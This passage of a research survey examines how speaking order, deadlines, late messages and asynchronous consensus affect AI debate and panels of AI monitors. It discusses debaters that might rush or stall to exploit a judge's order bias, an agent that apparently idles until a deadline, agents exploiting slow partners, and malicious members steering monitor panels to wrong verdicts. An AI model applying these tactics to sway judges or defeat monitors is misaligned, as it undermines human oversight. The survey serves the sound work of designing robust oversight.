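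*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model judge favoured the second speaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates between four other models on 145 moral and opinion questions. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the pairing's 290 sequential debates.

This result may have as much to do with the choice of sides as with order. The first speaker always chose which side to argue, leaving the other to the second. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge's personality that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own views, and it often picked a side to suit that personality. The actual judge didn't have that personality and was told to be objective. First speakers may therefore have chosen the side that was harder to defend.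 The side clearly mattered a lot, because the judge chose the same one in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, whoever was arguing for it.

Two comparisons using questions with known answers found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous turns. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of model judges in a study covering nine sets of questions, including science, logic and reading comprehension. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the advantage of arguing for the true answer, which could be at most 2. It was 1.39 in sequential debates of two turns and 1.37 in those of four, compared with 1.38 and 1.42 in simultaneous debates. The judge scored 1.24 without debate, so it could already solve many of these school math problems and had less need to rely on the debaters.

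These results don't necessarily conflict with a bias towards the second speaker. If the correct side speaks second half the time, the bias helps it in those debates and hurts it in the others, so average accuracy can stay the same. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured one position, and more so in debate than in the other formats they tested. Carro and colleagues counted wins by position, which reveals such a bias, but couldn't measure accuracy because their questions had no agreed answers.

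### Order among agents that vote

When agents pool their answers without a judge, speaking first can be an advantage for a different reason. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied teams of two weaker agents and one stronger agent. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, then decided by majority vote. The experiment covered ten combinations of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions.

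Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models disagreed when working alone and the team adopted one of their two answers. The team adopted the strong model's answer 80% of the time when the strong agent spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. The team's accuracy fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. Even with the strong agent last, the team did better than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%.

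Only the first agent in the first round writes without having seen another answer, so its answer can influence everything that follows. Xu and colleagues cite another experiment in which agents wrote their answers independently and the researchers changed only the order in which the other agents read them. Answers read later had more influence. An answer may therefore gain influence either by coming early and shaping what others write or by being the last one they read.

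Publishing answers on arrival would often put the weaker agents first, since smaller models and models that don't reason at length tend to answer sooner. Xu and colleagues tested two speaking orders, and this one was less accurate. When the strong agent spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable recovered 9.6 of the 21 points of lost influence and 1.6 of the 2.3 points of lost accuracy. Having the agents write their first answers simultaneously would address the cause more directly, but the study didn't test this.

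### When speed becomes a tactic

If messages appear as they arrive and order affects the verdict, debaters can improve their chances by changing when they answer. Suppose the first speaker wins 60% of debates between equally good debaters, and rushing an argument lowers a debater's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. The table shows Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob takes his time | Bob rushes |
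|---|---|---|
| Alice takes her time | 50% | 44% |
| Alice rushes | 56% | 50% |

Alice and Bob each do better by rushing, whatever the other does. If both rush, neither gains anything, and the judge has to decide between two hurried arguments.

If speaking second is better, each debater waits for the other. A deadline ends the wait but encourages both to answer at the last moment, when a small network delay can make an honest message late. The experiments gave conflicting results on which position is better, so a designer can't easily predict whether debaters will rush or stall. Trained debaters might learn whichever habit works on their particular judge. No experiment described here let the debaters choose when to answer, so these effects are predictions.

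Publishing replies as they arrive also fails the requirement that strategies form an equilibrium under every scheduler, because delivery order can change who wins.

### Choosing an order

A fixed speaking order removes the incentive to race, and some protocols, such as the halving game, need one. But if the judge favours one speaking position, the same role benefits in every debate.

Randomising the order spreads this advantage evenly over many debates, but the advantage can still decide an individual debate. The judge has to draw the order before anyone writes in a sequential debate, but in a simultaneous one can wait until both messages are in, so that neither side can adapt its argument to its position. The draw is necessary even when the judge holds messages, because one still has to come first on the page. Kenton and colleagues always put Alice's argument before Bob's, even in simultaneous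 debates. If a system put the earlier arrival first instead, speed would again affect the order.

The judge could also read the debate in both orders. Suppose a judge is right in both orders in 60% of debates, wrong in both in 20%, and sides with whoever comes second in the remaining 20%. This judge is right 70% of the time, whether it reads one order chosen at random or reads both and tosses a coin when the verdicts differ. But reading both orders shows the judge which verdicts depend on order. In the 80% of debates where the two verdicts agree, they are right 75% of the time, and the judge can send the other 20% of debates for further review.

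This may explain why judging both orders didn't change average accuracy in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, who concluded that randomising the order was enough. Randomising requires half as many judgements, and it may well be enough for training, where the judge's verdicts are averaged over many debates. For a single important decision, it seems worth judging both orders to see whether the verdict changes.

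Having the judge read both orders works only for simultaneous debates. Carro and colleagues point out that swapping the messages in a sequential debate would make it incoherent, because Bob's messages answer Alice's. The debaters would have to hold a second debate with their positions reversed, which doubles both the wait for their answers and the judge's work. A model can judge the second version without remembering the first, but if the judges are human, a different person would have to read it.

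## How language-model agents handle deadlines and late messages

A chess clock protects an honest debater only if the debater can pace itself. Bob needs to know roughly how much time he has used and change his behaviour as the deadline nears, for example by sending the objection he has instead of searching for a better one. If Alice sends a corrected list of papers while he is writing, he also has to revise whatever the correction affects and keep the rest. Experiments on language-model agents suggest that an agent can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another.

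### Negotiating against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The agents had to agree on seven issues, such as salary, location and starting date. Each had a private table of how much each option was worth to it, and both could gain by conceding on issues that were worth less to them. On each turn, an agent could make a proposal, accept the other's latest one, or walk away and take an outside offer.

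The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The time they spent generating text counted toward this limit, and the simulation also deducted speaking time at 150 words per minute, so a 100-word message used an extra 40 seconds. The prompts explained this deduction, but the agents had no clock. In the control condition, the prompt gave the total time only at the start, while in the other condition each incoming message also showed the seconds left.

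The table shows how often GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal. Each combination of time limit and condition covers 100 negotiations.

| Time limit | Total time given once | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

When the limit was five to nine turns instead, the same model closed 98% to 100% of deals, so it could clearly negotiate. But a turn limit is also easier to meet, because a long message uses one turn, just as a short one does. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from losing track of time.

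The countdown mainly made the agents more likely to accept offers. For offers of equal value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were about six times higher with the countdown. What the agents offered and how many words they used barely changed.

The simulated speech doesn't explain the effect. Without it, the countdown raised the share of deals closed within a 30-second limit from 1% to 84%. With limits of two minutes or more, the agents closed every deal with or without the countdown. In a second, harder hiring scenario, the countdown raised the share only from 0% to between 3% and 5% at the longer limits, which is too low to support much of a conclusion about how well the result generalises.

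### Knowing the time and acting on it

A countdown might help because the agents otherwise don't know how much time is left, or because it prompts them to hurry. To test which, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number of seconds with a reminder on every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The reminder led to more deals than the countdown did, even though it didn't include the time left. The model could change its strategy when prompted, without knowing the exact time.

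In May 2026, they tried two more prompts on three models. One repeated the total time limit on every turn. The other told agents to choose a move only after estimating the time used and the time left. The table gives the share of deals closed. Each row has its own baselines, because results for the same model drifted between batches.

| Model | Added prompt | Total time given once | With the added prompt | Remaining time shown |
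|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeat the total | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeat the total | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeat the total | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Track the time | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Track the time | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | Track the time | 16% | 14% | 35% |

The countdown beat the baseline in all six rows. Tracking the time worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but it didn't help GPT-5-mini.

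The tracking prompt's method for estimating elapsed time may explain part of this difference. The prompt told agents to divide the number of words so far by 2.5 words per second, which counts speaking time but leaves out the time the models spent generating text. In the original experiment, the average limit was 300 seconds. GPT-5.1-chat-latest used about 627 words per negotiation, or 251 seconds of speech. GPT-5-mini used only 378 words, or 151 seconds, because it wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each message. For GPT-5-mini, this method would have shown half the time remaining when the clock ran out.

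This explanation is an inference and can't be complete. When the researchers removed the speech deduction, GPT-5-mini closed 95% to 98% of deals with only the total time, but 21% to 60% when it also had to track the time.

In the original experiment, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal for nine of the ten model configurations, and five of the increases were statistically significant. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, closed the most deals, 45% without the countdown and 72% with it. Qwen3-8B closed about 31% in both conditions with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message, which left time for only about two messages per negotiation, and it closed almost no deals. A debater with a fixed pool of time could run out in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in any setting, so its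 results are little evidence of how it handles time.

### Newer models with access to a clock

Nobody appears to have repeated the negotiation experiment with models from 2026. The closest check is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks, including science questions, programming and research. The agents could check a clock and were asked in the prompt to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours.

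| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Runs more than 5% over | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Typical error in running time | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Typical error in forecasting its own running time | 2.9 times | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |

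The prompt told agents to fill the requested time, not to finish within it, so an overrun is not a missed deadline. Still, Astra, a current model, was able to control its running time fairly closely. Most of its overruns came on the shortest time requested for each task, and the median overrun was 15% of the requested time. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

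Astra was much worse at forecasting how long a task would take when the task had no set time. All three models guessed too high in 63% to 83% of cases. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found larger overestimates, of four to seven times, across four model families. If a judge set each deadline at the agent's forecast, Sol would overrun on at most 17% of the tasks and Fable on at most 37%. But a dishonest debater could ask for more time than it needs.

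Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken when the record contained timestamps. Sol's estimates were then typically off by 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues to the time, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of more than five, and Astra's and Fable's by a factor of about 2.6. For Sol and Astra, most of this error came from short science questions. A debate turn may resemble those questions more than a programming task, because a transcript of arguments contains few clues to the time.

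A debater that has a clock may not check it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested five models on conversations that resumed after a gap. When the user's message left out the date, the models checked the clock in 158 of 210 replies, but one model did so in only 1 of 42.

A debater may use all its time without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read 49 transcripts in which Astra had finished a multi-step task on time. In 11, it was still making progress near the end; in 24, it was rechecking earlier work; and in 14, it had apparently finished and put itself to sleep. They don't treat this as evidence that Astra was evading oversight, since it had been asked to use the full period. But a debater with this much control over its timing could stall until just before a deadline.

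### The answers a deadline removes

Even a debater that knows the time has to choose between a quick answer and a better one. *Late but Valuable* measured this trade-off on synthetic decisions to accept or reject a laboratory sample. If the model's answer was late, the system rejected the sample by default. Accepting a good sample scored 1, accepting a bad one scored −1, and rejecting scored 0, with a very small processing penalty then subtracted.

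With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Claude Haiku 5.5's on-time answers in thinking mode were worth an average of 0.05 more than the default. Its late answers would have been worth 0.25 more if they had arrived in time. Answers that used more than 400 thinking tokens would have been worth 0.53 more, but all of them were late.

It is therefore misleading to measure quality and punctuality separately and multiply them. Suppose every answer is valid, a share t arrives on time, and the average gains over the default are v(on time) and v(late). Multiplying the share by the average gain of all answers overstates the gain the system receives by

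t(1 − t)(v(late) − v(on time)).

If half the answers arrive on time, and the gain is 0.05 for each of those and 0.35 for each of the rest, the average gain is 0.2. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average gain predicts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the system receives only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The formula gives the difference, 0.075.

A debate that treats silence as concession could lose its most valuable answers in the same way. Missing the deadline doesn't matter if Bob has no objection, but real objections may take the longest to find. This is an inference from a simple task with a very short deadline.

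A busy server can make the loss much larger. In the same study, 79% of a smaller model's thinking answers met a 45-second deadline when eight requests arrived together, but only 1% did when 56 arrived together.

### Messages that arrive during a task

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) distinguishes interruptions that cut a model's reasoning short from those that change the problem while the model is reasoning, as late messages often do. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with late messages. In each of 200 tasks, a main agent gives parts of the work to subagents and keeps working while their reports come in.

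Reports would naturally arrive at different times in each run, so a controller holds each finished report until the task reaches a chosen state, such as the main agent having received a particular earlier report. The controller delivers one report at a time and normally allows up to four responses before the next. If the chosen state never occurs, it releases the report after a maximum wait. In one task, an old offer for a shopping cart arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement for $42, and the agent should leave that agreement unchanged.

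Each task has one report whose handling counts towards the score. A hidden checklist sets out what the agent must change, what it must preserve, what it must not do and what it must check again. The process score P is the average over whichever of these four apply, and the outcome score Q measures whether the final result meets the requirements for that report. The overall score is

100 × (P + Q)/2.

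For example, one agent made the required changes to a research proposal and preserved its original goals, but never properly checked the revision. The task had no forbidden changes, so P was 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3. An agent that finishes before the report arrives scores 0.

The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest. Reference programs written for each event scored 96 to 99, so the requirements were achievable. Agents did worst when a report arrived twice (8.6 on average) or a subagent failed (12.2). They averaged 29.1 when an authoritative result arrived late and 40.2 when an outdated report arrived after newer information. Telling three of the agents to rebuild the plan after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

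Zeng and colleagues also ran the tasks with batched delivery, where the main agent received all the reports together after every subagent had finished, much like a round of debate. All nine agents completed fewer tasks with asynchronous delivery, by 1 to 6 percentage points. On average, they completed 26.0% of tasks, compared with 29.7% with batched delivery. In one failed run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still had a required set of plans, a mistake similar to a judge ruling before Bob's objection arrives. The shutdown cancelled that subagent.

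The subagents ran separately in the two conditions and may have produced different reports, so the experiment doesn't prove that delivery caused the whole difference. Still, the difference was in a consistent direction across nine agents, which is some evidence for waiting until a round is complete when the delay is acceptable.

### Reading a log as it arrives

An agent that waits for all of a continuous stream of input will find faults late. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built an agent from several processes that run the same model and share its memory. One process can read new input while another is still reasoning. They tested it on 34 tasks of finding faults, such as memory leaks, in a stream of system logs. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A model step produces one token, or one for each process running at the time.

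| Agent | Correct answers out of 34 | Average share of log events before answering | Model steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, answers at the end | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| Sequential, may answer early | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
| Sequential, may also skip parts of the log | 9 | 66% | 3,686 |
| Asynchronous | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

The asynchronous agent answered after reading little more than half the log and got two fewer answers right than the agent that read everything. Most of the earlier detection seems to come from permission to answer early, since the sequential agent with that permission read only slightly more. The asynchronous agent's clearer advantage is that it needed far fewer model steps. With only 34 tasks, a difference of two or three correct answers could easily be chance.

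The agents also needed an instruction to ignore unrelated problems and keep their reasoning short. Without it, the model fell behind the log and got less than 10% of the tasks right.

In another test, Yakushev and colleagues gave an agent an image containing an error and replaced it with the correct image partway through the agent's reasoning. The agent could use the correction, but its accuracy was lower when the correction came later, partly because some corrections arrived after the agent had answered.

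### Applying these results to debate

The negotiation results suggest that an overseer should tell debaters on every turn how much time remains, or set limits in turns or tokens, with a clock as a backup. Debate experiments often already limit turns or length. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt gives debaters three rounds and a word limit and does not mention a clock. Because the negotiating models reacted so differently to the same prompts, the overseer should test the time display on the model that will debate.

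None of these experiments tested an honest debater before a judge, and their incentives differed from those in a debate. In the negotiations, both sides usually lost if time ran out, and the countdown helped by getting them to accept an offer. In a debate, one side may gain when the other runs out of time, and an honest Bob should send his best objection rather than give in. The subagents in the asynchronous tasks shared the main agent's goal, and no opponent was trying to mislead the reader of the logs.

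In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by exploiting the other's cooperation. As delays grew, agents began to exploit slower responses without being told to, though very long delays reduced the cycles of exploitation. This suggests a risk in showing both debaters both clocks, since Alice could send her longest argument when Bob has the least time to answer it. Showing each debater only its own clock would make this harder, although Alice could still estimate Bob's remaining time from when his replies arrive.

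## Panels of agents that must agree without waiting for everyone

The rules described so far mostly rely on a trusted judge to make the final decision, but some oversight has no such judge. Suppose different organisations run seven monitors, each controlling access to one part of a system, and the monitors must jointly allow or block an agent's action. If each monitor counts the votes itself, they can reach different decisions. For example, three might vote to allow the action and three to block it, while the seventh vote, to allow, is late. A monitor that stops counting before the last vote arrives has a tie and blocks the action, while one that waits for it counts four votes to three and allows the action.

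In distributed computing, consensus is the task of reaching one common decision. It is harder than collecting opinions because each member has to know when its own count can no longer conflict with any other member's.

### The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem

The 1985 paper by Fischer and colleagues, which supplied the earlier premise that a dead computer looks like a slow one, is best known for a theorem about consensus. In its model, a panel has at least two members, and each starts with a vote of 0 or 1. Members follow a deterministic protocol and can't change a decision once they have made it. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but after any finite delay and in any order. A protocol should meet three requirements:

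- No two members ever decide differently.
- Both 0 and 1 are possible decisions, which excludes a protocol that always decides 0.
- If at most one member stops, some member eventually decides.

The theorem is that no protocol meets all three requirements. This is a strong result because it holds even when only one member has to decide and a faulty member can only stop, not lie.

The proof follows the moments when the panel is "open", meaning that it could still reach either decision depending on the order of later events.

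1. Some set of starting votes leaves the panel open. Suppose instead that the starting votes always fixed the decision. Take a set of votes that leads to 0 and change one vote at a time until the panel reaches a set that leads to 1. At some point, changing a single member's vote changes the decision. But if that member stops before sending anything, the others can't know how it voted, so they must decide the same way in both cases.
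2. The scheduler can deliver any waiting message and leave the panel open, if it picks the right moment. Suppose instead that delivering some message always fixed the decision. Then at some point, delivering it now leads to 0, while delivering it after one other event leads to 1. If the two events happen to different members, their order makes no difference, so they must happen to the same member, say Carol. Now let Carol pause. The others can't tell whether she has stopped, so they must decide without her. When she resumes, the scheduler can still choose either order of events, and one of them leads to the opposite decision.
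3. The scheduler therefore delivers the oldest message first, each time at a moment that leaves the panel open. It can do this forever.

No member fails in this endless run, and every message arrives, but the protocol is still vulnerable because it has to allow for a failure. Fischer and colleagues also show that consensus is possible if a majority of members are running and the failed ones all stopped before the protocol began. The difficulty therefore comes from members that might stop partway through.

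In the earlier debate, the judge could not rule safely because Bob might have evidence that nobody else had. A panel can't guarantee a common verdict even if every member already has a sound opinion. In practice, the panel would run forever only if delays fell in exactly the wrong places every time, which seems unlikely unless someone controls the network.

### Ways round the theorem

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways to make consensus possible: adding randomness, timing assumptions, failure detectors that report which members have stopped, or stronger synchronisation methods.

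Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, used coin tosses. Let n be the number of members and f the largest number that may fail. If failed members only stop, each round goes as follows:

1. Each member sends its vote to everyone and waits for n − f votes, including its own.
2. If more than n/2 of these votes are the same, the member sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends a blank.
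3. It waits for n − f proposals or blanks. If more than f of them propose the same value, it decides on that value. If at least one proposes a value, it adopts that value as its next vote. If all are blank, it tosses a coin.

Two members can't propose different values in the same round, because each value would need votes from a majority of the panel. If one member decides after receiving more than f proposals, every other member receives at least one of them, because each member misses at most f messages. The others then adopt the same value and decide on it in the next round. If nobody decides, the members eventually toss matching coins. The protocol ends with probability 1, even against a scheduler that has full information about the system, but no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

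If all seven members toss coins, the results all match one time in 64. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially, although it stays constant if f is at most about the square root of n. Aguilera and Toueg (2012) say in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* that later algorithms are more efficient, but they still consider this one the simplest. For a panel of AI monitors, dozens of rounds might be acceptable, because a program can exchange the recorded votes without rerunning the models.

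A bigger concern for oversight is that when members' initial votes are split, a coin flip can decide whether a harmful action goes ahead. The protocol guarantees that members will agree, but it guarantees which decision they reach only if they all start with the same vote. The randomness in a language model's answers does not get around the theorem by itself, because the protocol has to use randomness to break deadlocks.

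Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, instead assume that the system is partially synchronous. Guessing a deadline and treating late members as faulty would not work, because if the deadline were too short, every member would soon count as faulty and the guarantee would cover nobody.

In their protocols, a member asks the others to switch to a value that it has found acceptable. It decides on that value once so many of them have confirmed the switch that no other value can become acceptable later. Members therefore never reach conflicting decisions, however long messages take, and they finish once delays have stayed within the bound for long enough. In a panel of monitors, an outage would delay the verdict but would not lead members to different verdicts.

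The table shows the smallest panel that can cope with two faulty members.

| Method | Faulty members stop | Faulty members lie |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, asynchronous | Impossible | Impossible |
| Deterministic, partially synchronous | 5 | 7 |
| Ben-Or's coin tosses, asynchronous | 5 | 11 |

A randomised protocol that Bracha published in 1984 reduces the 11 to 7.

A trusted coordinator avoids the problem by counting the votes and announcing the result. But if it stops, nobody gets a verdict. The members can replace it only by agreeing that it has failed, which is another consensus problem. Doing without a trusted mediator requires a larger panel under the earlier bounds.

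Agreement can also be slow when members take turns as coordinator. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) simulated designs in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. In the worst case, when faulty leaders followed one another, the time to reach agreement grew almost in proportion to their number. In Jo and Park's own design, evaluators score all the answers at once and combine the scores in a way that a minority can't distort much. This took about 221 seconds however many members were faulty. But the design is synchronous, because it assumes a known bound on network delay and needs a generous timeout for writing answers.

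### Recreating rounds with a synchroniser

If the members are slow but reliable, a panel can run any protocol designed for rounds by using a synchroniser, which Awerbuch introduced in 1985. In a simple version, each member sends every other member a numbered message in every round, even if it has nothing to say. It starts round 2 only after receiving everyone's round 1 message, and stores any messages that arrive early until their round begins.

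Each member then receives the same messages in each round as it would in a synchronous system, so a deterministic protocol gives the same verdict, only later. No member can get more than one round ahead of another, so if one stops, the whole panel stalls.

No deterministic synchroniser can avoid this stall in an asynchronous system. With real rounds, a panel can reach consensus even if one member stops. A synchroniser that carried on without the stopped member would let the panel do the same over an asynchronous network, which contradicts the theorem. Under partial synchrony, Dwork and colleagues show how to build shared clocks that keep running despite failures. To tolerate f faulty members, the panel needs at least 2f + 1 members if the faulty ones only stop, and 3f + 1 if they can lie and messages carry no signatures.

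### How many answers to wait for

A panel that can't wait for everyone needs a quorum. Suppose that up to f of the n members may fail, either by stopping or by lying. A member can't safely wait for more than n − f answers, because the other f may never arrive. But the missing members may be honest and slow, in which case up to f of the answers that did arrive may be false. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which outnumber the false ones only if

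n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

With n = 7 and f = 2, each member waits for five answers. At most two are false, so at least three are honest. With six members, each could wait for only four answers, and two of those might be false, allowing a tie.

The same inequality prevents conflicting verdicts. Suppose a verdict needs five matching votes, and one monitor hears from members 1 to 5 while another hears from members 3 to 7. Any two groups of five share at least three members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest member doesn't vote both ways, so the two groups can't support opposite verdicts. With six members and groups of four, the overlap might be only two members, both of whom could lie by telling each group something different.

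If all seven answers were sure to arrive, the panel could tolerate up to three liars, because the honest members would still outnumber them. Not waiting for everyone reduces that limit to two.

This calculation assumes that honest members are right. If one of the three honest members makes a mistake, the false answers win by three to two. Tolerating two liars and one honest mistake requires f = 3, and so at least ten members. Even ten may not be enough if the members are copies of one model, because they may all make the same mistake.

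### What a quorum of the fastest leaves out

The quorum rule limits how many answers may be false, but it doesn't correct for any differences between the answers that arrive first and the rest. If careful answers take longer, the first to arrive will tend to be hasty.

Suppose four of the seven monitors answer quickly and are right 60% of the time, while three answer slowly and are right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, and the majority decides. In the last column, two liars replace two of the quick monitors.

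| Answers counted | All members honest | Two liars |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 92% right | 70% right |
| Five chosen at random | 88% right | 64% right |
| First five to arrive | 79% right | 32% right |

Most of the loss comes from which answers the panel counts, not how many. The effect is much worse with liars, because a liar can skip examining the case and always be among the first to answer. The bias may also favour allowing the action, since problems, like Bob's objections, may take the longest to find.

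The earlier measurements from *Late but Valuable* fit this pattern, since one model's late answers were worth more than its punctual ones. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from panels in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*. They began by measuring how much the slowest member delays the panel, using GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average number of rounds the panel took to agree and the seconds each answer took in a round.

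| Questions | Rounds | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| Competition maths | 4.1 | 5.8 | 29.4 | 370.6 |

The slowest model varied from round to round. On school maths, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in half of the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%, so leaving out one slow model in advance would not have solved the problem.

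Ruan and colleagues then varied how many matching answers a panel of five smaller models needed on olympiad problems. Accepting the first answer took 17 seconds, but almost none of the answers were right. Requiring three matching answers took 1,346 seconds and gave about 43% accuracy, and requiring four or five took longer without improving accuracy. The one-answer result doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a panel that accepts the first answer also has no vote and no discussion.

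The main comparison suggests that stopping before everyone has answered can have little effect on scores. Panels of three that stopped once two members had agreed for two consecutive rounds scored within 2.5 percentage points of panels that waited for everyone. On the olympiad problems, for example, they scored 47%, compared with 49.5% for the panels that waited.

This is encouraging, but it may not apply to monitors. Two hasty members who both get a maths problem wrong will often give different answers, so the panel will have to wait. If both are wrong in a vote to allow or block an action, they will always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

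One remedy is to combine a quorum with a minimum wait. The panel could leave the vote open for ten minutes, count the votes that have arrived, and fall back on the quorum rule only if some members are still missing. Careful members would then lose their votes only when they were unusually slow. But the panel would have to wait ten minutes in every case, unless all the members answered sooner.

### Experiments on agreement between language models

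A panel can fail by not finishing or by agreeing on a wrong value. The second failure is harder to notice because it looks the same as success.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found that panels failed mostly by not finishing. Panels of 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In each round, all agents proposed a number with a short explanation, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

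Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with every agent agreeing on one of the starting numbers. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Warning the larger model that some agents might be malicious reduced its success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. Panels of eight honest agents agreed much less often when one to four malicious agents joined them, but they rarely stopped on an invalid result.

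Since the honest agents were trying to agree and no messages were lost, these failures came from how the models carried out the task. An ordinary program given the same starting numbers could have picked the lowest one in a single round.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested how much a simple program could help. They ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B and a varying number of malicious ones. In theory, a suitable algorithm can guarantee agreement with up to seven malicious members. The models often failed well below that limit. With two or four malicious members, they agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the models' answers.

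The researchers then added a filter. If the panel had B malicious members, the filter removed the B lowest and B highest proposals before each honest agent saw them. Agreement rose to between 90% and 100%. A filter set for six malicious members produced agreement in every run, even when there were none, so overestimating the number did no harm. Each of these figures comes from only ten runs. The malicious agents also pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter works best, and a subtler attacker could propose numbers that the filter would keep.

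*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the problem of agents agreeing on wrong answers. In one test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three malicious agents discussed competition maths problems for six rounds. The honest agents each solved every problem when working alone. The discussion used an existing method that gives more weight to confident answers, and the malicious agents claimed complete confidence in wrong ones. Afterwards, a majority of the honest agents had the right answer on only 10% of problems.

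Lee and colleagues had each agent score the other agents' answers itself and discard up to three that it rated below its own. The honest majority was then right on 93.3% of problems. Three of the seven agents were malicious, which is more than the n > 3f rule allows, but the agents could check a maths answer for themselves, which the rule doesn't assume. Even the better method did worse than no discussion, since the four honest agents' original answers would have outvoted the other three every time.

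These three experiments can't show how delay affects a panel, because they all used synchronised rounds. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, a timeout means that 50 rounds passed, not that an agent was slow. Ruan and colleagues let panels continue without slow members, and some of their tests used commercial models with real delays. But their protocol assumes that faulty members stop and never lie. None of the four studies combined lying members with variable delays.

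### Members who change their minds

Classical consensus treats a vote as a fixed input, but language models often change their answers after reading others. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, the first switches to 13, the correct answer, which makes 13 the majority. A panel that stopped after one round would have settled on 17. Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of its 100 answers to exam questions when it saw answers from DeepSeek-R1.

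Their protocol, Aegean, therefore accepts an answer only when enough agents give it for a set number of consecutive rounds. A leader sends out the task, collects answers from a quorum, shows them to all the agents and asks for revised answers. If the leader stops, the others elect a new one, which starts from the latest set of answers that a quorum can supply. On school maths, accepting an answer after one round gave 85% accuracy, and requiring two rounds gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and was no more accurate.

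Aegean's formal guarantee is weaker than consensus. The panel may give several answers over time, as long as their quality never falls. This could suit a panel improving a report, but not one deciding whether to allow an irreversible action, because it can't withdraw permission afterwards.

The guarantee also assumes that an agent reading several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's test doesn't fully support this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of a set of competition problems, so Llama 3.1-8B should have solved at least as many after seeing its solutions, but it solved only 54.4%.

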